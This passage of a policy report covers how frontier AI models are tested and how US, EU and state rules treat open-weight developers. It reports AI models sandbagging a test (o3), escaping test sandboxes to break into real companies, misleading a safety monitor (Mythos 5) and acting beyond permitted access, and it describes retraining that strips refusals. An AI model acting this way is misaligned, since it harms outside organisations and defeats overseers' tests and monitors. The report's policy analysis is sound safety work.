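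A law could use all three kinds of tester. The developer would test every model and hand its records to a verifier, which would repeat the tests that mattered most to the release decision. The government institute would concentrate on biological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks and rerun some of the verifiers' tests. It could also test models from companies like Laboratory A that can't afford outside help.

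### Results that gave a false picture

Even honest testers can get a misleading result if a model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave well in the test but differently for customers. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, described a case in which OpenAI's o3 read that it might not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test. Its written reasoning contained a plan to get some questions wrong. Deliberate underperformance, which testers call sandbagging, is especially troublesome for threshold rules because it makes a dangerous model look safe.

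Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look for sandbagging from level 2 upwards, using access to the model's internal workings. A level 1 auditor, who mostly sees outputs, is less likely to find it. Weak elicitation also understates a model's ability, but it is easier to fix because testers can try again with better tools and more computing power.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence a verifier wouldn't have when judging a model before release.

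Redactions can keep the public from seeing the reasons for a conclusion. For the March review, METR saw an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and discussed what the company had removed from the public version. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

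Some redaction is justified because a full description of a safeguard can help people defeat it. The law should give the regulator the full text and require the auditor to state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary review disputed redactions in verifiers' reports, but it has no similar procedure for the annual audits. Its clauses on those audits also conflict. One gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report on request, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

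### Tests that harmed outsiders

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a safety test its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and breached Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

In Anthropic's tests, each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third stopped after concluding that its target was real. The models lacked the usual cyber safeguards because the tests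 were meant to measure their full ability.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. All four took place in environments built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. It also notes that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, which Meta confirmed, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems.

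Better network settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but the models' behaviour also contributed to them. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By September it had changed its view. It had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and found that the models had tended to dismiss signs that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. Nothing in its pre-release tests had indicated misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

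These models did some of their harm while treating real systems as a test. Researchers usually worry about a different effect of evaluation awareness, that a model will behave better because it has detected a test. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automated monitor into treating the environment as simulated, and the monitor would have missed the incident. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened worked reliably when Anthropic tried them on the same behaviour.

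### Rules for testing safely

A government that requires dangerous-capability tests should also require testers to contain them. The FRONTIER Act sets no explicit containment rules, though the Under Secretary could probably add some to the minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the conditions that it now asks outside testers to accept, and they offer a reasonable starting point:

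- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second isolated environment.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because models often look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- Tell the model which systems it may and may not touch, in the form of instructions.
- Monitor the model's actions and network traffic live, and stop the run if it leaves the permitted area.

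The statute could require isolation, live monitoring and a named person with authority to stop a test, and leave the technical settings to standards. It should also require testers to keep full transcripts. Anthropic revised its explanation only after weeks of further analysis, and has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Without transcripts, METR would have had to rely on the company's account.

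Incident-reporting rules also need to cover tests. The Illinois Act defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a developer probably wouldn't have to report a test in which a model broke into a company and stole data. The FRONTIER Act includes any loss of control of a model, which might cover such a test, but it doesn't define "loss of control". Both set a 72-hour deadline that starts only when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has occurred. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. A duty to review test logs promptly would shorten such delays, and a duty to notify affected outsiders would help organisations that haven't noticed the intrusion.

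Some abilities appear only when a model can use the live internet, so testers would miss them under full isolation. A tester who needs that access could apply for an exception, list the systems the model may reach and show that the monitor can stop the model. Government institutes should follow the same rules as other testers. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

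## Testing a model whose weights will be published

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to modify it, so a test of the released version covers only people who use it unmodified. Testers also have to estimate what the model could do after someone skilled has modified it. The most direct way is to deliberately build a more dangerous version and test it.

### What other people can change

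Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, or train it further on specialist material. They can also connect it to a search engine or hacking software, and let it work on a task for much longer than the developer did. These changes can greatly alter test results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss on questions about planning a biological attack before publishing it. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had retrained beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

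Most users couldn't do this retraining themselves, but one skilled person can upload the altered weights for everyone else. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, found almost no guardrails on open-weight models altered in this way. Testers should therefore imitate the most capable person likely to alter the model and share the result. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for an innocent purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

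Closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers retrain them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites researchers who used OpenAI's paid retraining service to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. The developer of a closed model can inspect the training data that customers send and shut the service down, but it should still test a retrained version before offering the service.

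Regulators can't easily move the testing duty to whoever modifies the model. For the 600-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers is 4.8 × 10^25 operations. An attacker who rents $1 million of chips at $2 an hour gets about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than 2 per cent of the threshold. As Gomes points out, the most dangerous changes need very little computing, so they fall below any such threshold. The original developer is usually the only company a regulator can require to test for them.

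### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then took the attacker's role and retrained gpt-oss with the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

OpenAI's researchers worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters. Further training brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero with little effect on its general ability. They then trained one version on specialist biology data, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from cybersecurity competitions, with access to a browser and a command line.

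The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The researchers also compared the biology version with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three Chinese open-weight models.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

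The version of gpt-oss retrained for hacking barely improved. Its gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model the researchers tried could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Retraining can therefore increase some dangers a great deal and others hardly at all, and a developer can't tell which without trying it.

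According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

The researchers retrained only gpt-oss, so the comparison underestimated what an attacker could do with the Chinese models and made gpt-oss look worse relative to them. Wallace and colleagues also list flaws that could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was: small training sets, simple tools, and no attempt to put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI ran the study while deciding whether to release its own product, although SecureBio helped with the biology tests.

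### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Worst-case testing measures how dangerous a modified model could become. Most safeguards have little tamper resistance, which is the ability to survive modification. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model not to use knowledge that remains in its weights, and researchers have repeatedly recovered such knowledge with at most a few hundred steps of further training.

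O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning about biological threats during training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset. For others, they removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms and, in some versions, a small AI classifier to review the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main dataset. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

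The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. After 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models showed little of this knowledge. They resisted the training for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The filtering did not measurably reduce their unrelated abilities. One of the safeguards added after training, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not undo the effects of filtering.

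The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied the missing information by including summaries of biology papers with the questions, much as a search tool would. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues respond that a person with such a search tool could read the text without the model. That is a good answer when one document contains everything the attacker needs, but a weaker one when the model's main contribution is to combine scattered facts.

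The attack that the filter withstood was also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 of rented computing, while the attacker in OpenAI's study could spend at least $1 million. The models were small too, and by the usual formula each took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, less than a four-thousandth of the American threshold for a frontier model. The researchers measured knowledge through test questions, which are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

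A partial filter may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming. A regulator shouldn't accept data filtering as evidence of safety unless the developer has also tried to teach the model what was removed.

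### Tests of the leading open-weight models in 2026

Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested several of the leading Chinese open-weight models. Most of the published results concern hacking.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on known software flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its safeguard results as a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model, because CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking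 or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's model did better on short tasks than on long attacks, but it was far cheaper to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for the closed models. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it hadn't tuned its set-up to get the most out of them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a research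 group, used a different index and found a lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a rare case in which governments published test results before the weights were available. Moonshot offered the model as a service from 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On 41 browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 on average. Moonshot then published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported.

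Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is considerably stronger. When Moonshot introduced the model in October, it said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need to modify it. Moonshot may well have reduced the model's ability, since nobody outside the company knows how well it would otherwise have done. But a regulator can't judge how dangerous a model still is from the developer's statement that it made the model less dangerous.

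*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. The 95 per cent confidence ranges run from about 7 to 65 per cent for Kimi and from 3 to 56 per cent for Mythos, so there were too few attempts to show which model is better. Each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker with a 30 per cent success rate would spend about $140 per break-in. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model could break into the hardest one.

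| Model | Results published | Results available before the weights were public? | Main hacking result | Did testers retrain the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Yes, inside OpenAI | No simulated network completed without hints | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No | About level with a closed model from February 2026 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | No | About level with a closed model from November 2025 on short tasks | No |
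| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes, by a few days | 32-step attack completed in 1 of 10 attempts | None reported |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | No | First network completed in 3 of 10 attempts | No |

The lack of retraining may not matter much for hacking, since these models rarely refused. It matters more for biology, where removing refusals made a large difference to gpt-oss. GLM-5.2 still declined some of CAISI's sensitive biology questions, so its score as shipped could be well below what it would score with its refusals removed.

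### What a rule could require

A drafter could turn this evidence into a short clause, with the numbers in brackets left for the regulator to set:

> Before letting anyone outside its control copy a frontier model's weights, a developer shall test a version modified to be as dangerous as an attacker could make it with [$1 million] of computing. The developer shall compare that version with the most capable open-weight models then available, modified in the same way. It shall not release the weights if the modified version exceeds the [threshold] for any covered harm when given [ten] times the computing that such an attacker could afford for each task today.

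The regulator should specify the minimum changes to make to the model before testing, or a developer might only remove its refusals. For each covered harm, the tester should also train the model on relevant material and give it suitable tools. If the developer relies on filtered training data, the tester should both supply the missing information and retrain the model, since this combination defeated every defence tested in *Deep Ignorance*.

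A fair comparison treats every model the same way, which OpenAI's study didn't do. Retraining all the rivals would multiply the cost, so a government institute could do it once and give each developer the scores. Small differences in score shouldn't decide a release, because the same model can score differently on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored about 21 per cent on a test of writing attacks in CAISI's July assessment and 24 per cent in CAISI's joint report with AISI two weeks later.

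The comparison can't replace a fixed threshold. If a rule let each new model exceed the best open-weight model by 3 points, the best score could rise by 30 points after ten releases, even if every developer complied. Wallace and colleagues warned about this kind of gradual increase and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. A drafter would still have to decide whether a model above the threshold may be published when an equally dangerous one is already available. That depends on how much weight the law gives to marginal risk.

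The extra computing in the clause leaves a margin for hardware becoming cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost $3,430 after three years and $1,000 after about six and a half. The margin wouldn't fully cover better tools or training methods, which can improve suddenly. A regulator could add a second margin by setting the release threshold below the level it considers dangerous. For example, if 50 per cent success on a test would worry it, it could set the threshold at 30 per cent.

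The developer also has to make the decision while it still controls every copy. Sending the weights to a hosting company or a business partner should count as release unless the recipient is bound to keep them secure. A developer can offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later, which leaves time for outside tests. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but the gap of eleven days was short, and the institutes could run only a selection of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A rule could require 30 days between launching the service and publishing the weights, and give an approved tester secure access to the weights. If the model failed, the developer could keep selling access while working on a safer version to publish.

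### Later abilities and the cost of testing

Testing a model before release cannot cover a training method that somebody invents three years later. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If the model's weights have been published, copies will remain in use after the finding lapses.

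Retesting would still be useful because it would warn the people who have to defend against the model. A government institute could test the most widely used open-weight models every year with the newest tools and publish what had changed. Hospitals and software companies could then fix the relevant weaknesses, although they might not have long. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

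Testing would take a larger share of revenue from some developers than from others. To imitate an attacker who spends $1 million on computing, a developer would have to spend about the same, plus salaries. That is 1.5 per cent of Laboratory B's average annual revenue. Laboratory A earns $10 million a year, so it would spend 10 per cent of its revenue, and it would have to pay again for each major release. Both laboratories spend about $500 million a year on AI, so either could probably afford one test. A university or start-up with a much smaller budget might not be able to, but few of them train models above 10^26 operations.

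Developers may find it harder to get the skills for this test than the money. OpenAI had its own training system, private biology datasets and staff who knew how to use both. A less capable team might retrain the model badly, get a low score and conclude that the model was safe. The developers who were worst at testing would then pass the rule most easily. An independent verifier or a government institute could do the retraining instead, at least for developers without an experienced team.

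A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring the tests in stages. The developer would first test a version with its refusals removed, good tools and a small amount of further training. If that version scored far below the threshold, the developer could stop there. Only models that came close to the threshold would need the full million-dollar tests. A developer could also apply a model's results to a smaller model from the same family, if the smaller one was weaker in every relevant field.

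The test creates a more dangerous model than the one the developer plans to publish. OpenAI did not release its retrained versions. A statute should require testers to keep the weights of retrained models under strict security and delete them when they are no longer needed. A small laboratory may find securing the weights harder than running the test, because it may never have had to protect a model from theft.

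## How existing rules treat open-weight developers

Governments have treated open-weight developers in three ways. The White House has reportedly left their models out of its review of new systems. The European Union excuses them from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The American state laws apply the same duties whether or not a developer publishes its weights, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill that also treated both kinds of developer equally, but the governor vetoed it.

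The table shows how each rule would apply if Laboratory B, the invented company with $200 million in revenue over three years, published its 600-billion-parameter model.

| Rule | Treatment of published weights | Result for Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, as reported | Exempt | No government review before release |
| EU AI Act | Less documentation, but only below systemic risk | Full duties, because the model is over the 10^25 threshold |
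| California, New York and Illinois laws | Same as closed models | Transparency report and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Same as closed models | Registration, safety framework, risk assessment and audit |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Same as closed models, with duties extending to most modified copies | Safety plan, safeguards and audit; no release if the risk was unreasonable |

### The White House exemption

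The June order based coverage on a model's hacking ability. The framework officials wrote to carry it out reportedly narrows coverage further, to closed models. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders know its contents only from people briefed on it, most of whom spoke anonymously.

Officials went through the framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google. Axios reported that the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, and that it does not clearly define the last two conditions. The framework also contains a statement that nothing in it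 should be read as restricting open models after release. Three people gave POLITICO a similar account of the exemption, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

Developers of open models therefore avoid a demanding, though voluntary, process. During the review, which could last up to 30 days, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its employees' access. Officials also asked for versions as close to release as possible, so the company would learn of a bad result when changing the model was most expensive.

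The accounts differ on whether the exemption covers foreign open models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes an exemption for open models made by American companies, while Axios describes one for open models in general. This may matter little in practice, because Chinese developers have no obvious reason to volunteer for review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

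It is also unclear when a model counts as open. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. If an American developer did the same, its model would be closed at launch and open eleven days later. The reported statement about open models protects them "once they've been released", which doesn't settle how officials should treat a model whose developer plans to publish it. If a plan were enough, a company could avoid review by announcing an open release and then postponing it indefinitely. A published rule could exempt only developers that commit to a release date, and require a review if they miss it.

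Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a safety test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, as MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The framework would not cover that version, however well it could hack, because its weights would be open. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to take part even with a closed model, because its systems may not count as state of the art.

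### The lobbying before the exemption

In July the administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, and some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions. On 24 July Nvidia and Microsoft led a public letter that described open-weight models as important to American technological leadership, Fortune (2026) reported. Two dozen companies and groups also signed, including Meta and IBM, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). The signatories asked lawmakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models in general, and the letter was not specifically about the review framework.

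The signatories had commercial reasons for their position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that only they control. White House adviser David Sacks had also publicly supported open-weight AI. In the week before the 4 August meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

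MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University and opposes the exemption, thinks it came partly from a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody has reported a direct link between Huang's meetings and the text. Officials may also have wanted more competition for the largest closed developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models.

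### Whether the exemption will last

Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell. China's state news agency, Xinhua, drawing on American coverage, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 in British hacking tests, which looks like the kind of jump officials had in mind, though Kimi is a Chinese model. There is no public record of an extension since.

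Officials also told companies they would hold a public event about the framework in August, Semafor reported. The text was still secret on 9 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a letter from more than 25 organisations asking the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which included organisations from the left and the right.

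Secrecy makes the exemption less useful to the companies it is meant to help. Officials left most smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They might want to submit one because customers could come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Exempt developers that wanted to offer their customers the same reassurance would need a published way to opt in.

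### Lighter duties in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers don't have to prepare either set of documentation, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Article 54 also exempts open-source developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

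The other two duties remain because, according to the Act's explanatory notes, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright. The documentation duties are easier to waive, since companies can examine a published model themselves.

To qualify for the relief, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, change and share the model freely. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that require a user to get separate permission above a certain number of customers, as Meta's Llama 3 licence does. A developer that charges for the model itself also loses the relief.

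The relief ends if the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then provide all the documentation and meet the systemic-risk duties described earlier, and the Act does not exempt open-weight models from these duties. The relief therefore reduces paperwork for less capable models but has little effect on the duties that matter most for safety.

Training compute usually determines whether a model is classed as posing systemic risk. Of the three models in the earlier examples, only the one with 40 billion active parameters is below the compute threshold, so its developer could skip the documentation if the licence qualified. The developer would lose this exemption if the Commission later designated the model as posing systemic risk, but people would already have the weights.

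These provisions already apply to new models, while developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the Act. The proposal mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, and left the open-source relief in Article 53 unchanged.

### SB 1047 and the fight over modified copies

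State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. At $2 per chip-hour, the 600-billion-parameter model would cost about $160 million to train, so the bill would have covered Laboratory B regardless of its revenue.

A covered developer had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm. The current state laws have no equivalent ban.

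Open-weight developers objected most to two parts of the bill. One required a developer to be able to shut a model down completely, and the early wording could be read as covering copies on computers the developer didn't control. The other extended the developer's duties to "derivatives", which included versions other people had modified. An early draft set no clear limit on how much someone could change a model before the original developer stopped being responsible for it.

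Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued against California's SB 1047 in August 2024, saying that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if somebody might later have to delete it. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared the bill to holding the maker of an electric motor responsible for a bomb that a customer built with it. Meta, which published the Llama models, also opposed the bill. Ng's comparison is weaker if the developer could have found the danger by testing, because the bill required reasonable care and did not make developers liable for every misuse.

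Legislators changed both parts. They limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. This largely answered Li's objection, because Laboratory B would only have needed to switch off its own copies. For derivatives, they first proposed a threshold of 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original model, but later settled on a fixed amount. Anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would become responsible for the new version.

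That cut-off was so high that the original developer would still have been responsible for the most worrying modifications. The attacker in the earlier example, who rents $1 million of chips, would reach only about 3 per cent of it, so Laboratory B would have had to take reasonable care against that attacker's version before publishing the weights. For an open-weight developer, this would probably have meant a worst-case test like the one OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss. The bill would have been hardest on a developer whose modified model proved dangerous in such a test, because it could not have used monitoring or account bans to reduce the risk.

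Other amendments in August dropped a proposed new agency and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

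One effect of Newsom's veto was to protect open-weight developers, but he did not give that as a reason in his veto message. His complaint about small models would, if anything, support covering more developers, including some that publish their weights.

### Equal treatment in the state laws

Newsom then asked a group of experts co-led by Li to advise on regulating frontier models. Their final report came out in June 2025, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but left out the shutdown duty, developers' duties for copies modified by others, and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

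SB 53 applies to both open and closed models because its definition of "deploy", like the FRONTIER Act's, includes publishing weights. An open-weight developer must therefore publish a transparency report. A large developer must also follow its published safety framework, even if it releases the model's weights.

One provision makes an allowance for published weights. It requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer secures its "unreleased" model weights against theft and tampering. The developer doesn't have to guard weights it has already published, but it must still protect weights before release, when a theft could put the model into circulation before testing is finished.

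The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban and follows California's approach. The Illinois law uses the same kind of coverage test and adds audits, which open-weight developers can undergo just as closed ones can.

Open-weight developers can accept the same rules as closed developers much more easily now than in 2024. SB 1047 would have held them responsible for what other people did to their models, while the current laws mainly require them to describe their own work honestly and keep their own promises. The drawback is that a developer can comply with all three state laws and still publish a model that becomes dangerous after cheap retraining, as long as the developer's framework allows the release.

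The state laws are less clear about modifiers. California's law counts the computing used for both the original training run and later changes, and it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model. A start-up that lightly retrained Laboratory B's published model might therefore become a frontier developer, because the total would exceed 10^26 operations even if the start-up had used only a tiny fraction of it. The start-up would then have to publish its own transparency report. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and they could prevent it by counting only the computing the modifier used, or by setting a minimum like the EU's one-third rule.

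### A new assessment when weights are released

The July text of the FRONTIER Act also covers open and closed developers on the same terms. It treats publishing a closed model's weights as a substantial modification, so a large developer that does this may have to produce a new risk assessment as well as the transparency report described earlier.

Suppose Laboratory B sold access to its model for six months and then decided to publish it. Its original assessment could have relied on filters and monitoring, but to assess the model honestly a second time, the laboratory would have to evaluate it without them. Laboratory B would still set its own risk thresholds and could approve the release even if the second assessment found a much higher risk than the first.

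The clause is less useful when a developer publishes the weights on the first day, because there is no earlier closed release to modify. The developer would make only the ordinary assessment before deployment. Congress could treat both cases alike by requiring developers to assume, in every assessment before an open release, that users will remove the safeguards.

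## Whether open-weight developers should be exempt: arguments and evidence

The White House framework reportedly exempts open-weight developers, while the American state laws give them the same duties as closed developers. Whether an exemption is better depends partly on what the law requires. A developer can still publish a model's weights after registering and testing it, but not if a regulator refuses it a licence. Most published arguments for an exemption are about licences and bans, and they are much weaker against registration and testing.

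### What each side would require

MacCarthy opposes the White House exemption but also thinks banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea. Under MacCarthy's proposal, every developer would go through the same assessment, and the government would ban any model that failed it. Harris (2023), who used to work at Meta, went further in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, calling for a pause on new open-weight releases until developers met a list of safety requirements, and for registration and licensing above a threshold. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that open publication had done more good than harm so far, but expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

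On the other side, Brooks (2025) argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that governments should permit powerful open models by default. Brooks previously led public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image-generating models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards models that nobody oversees.

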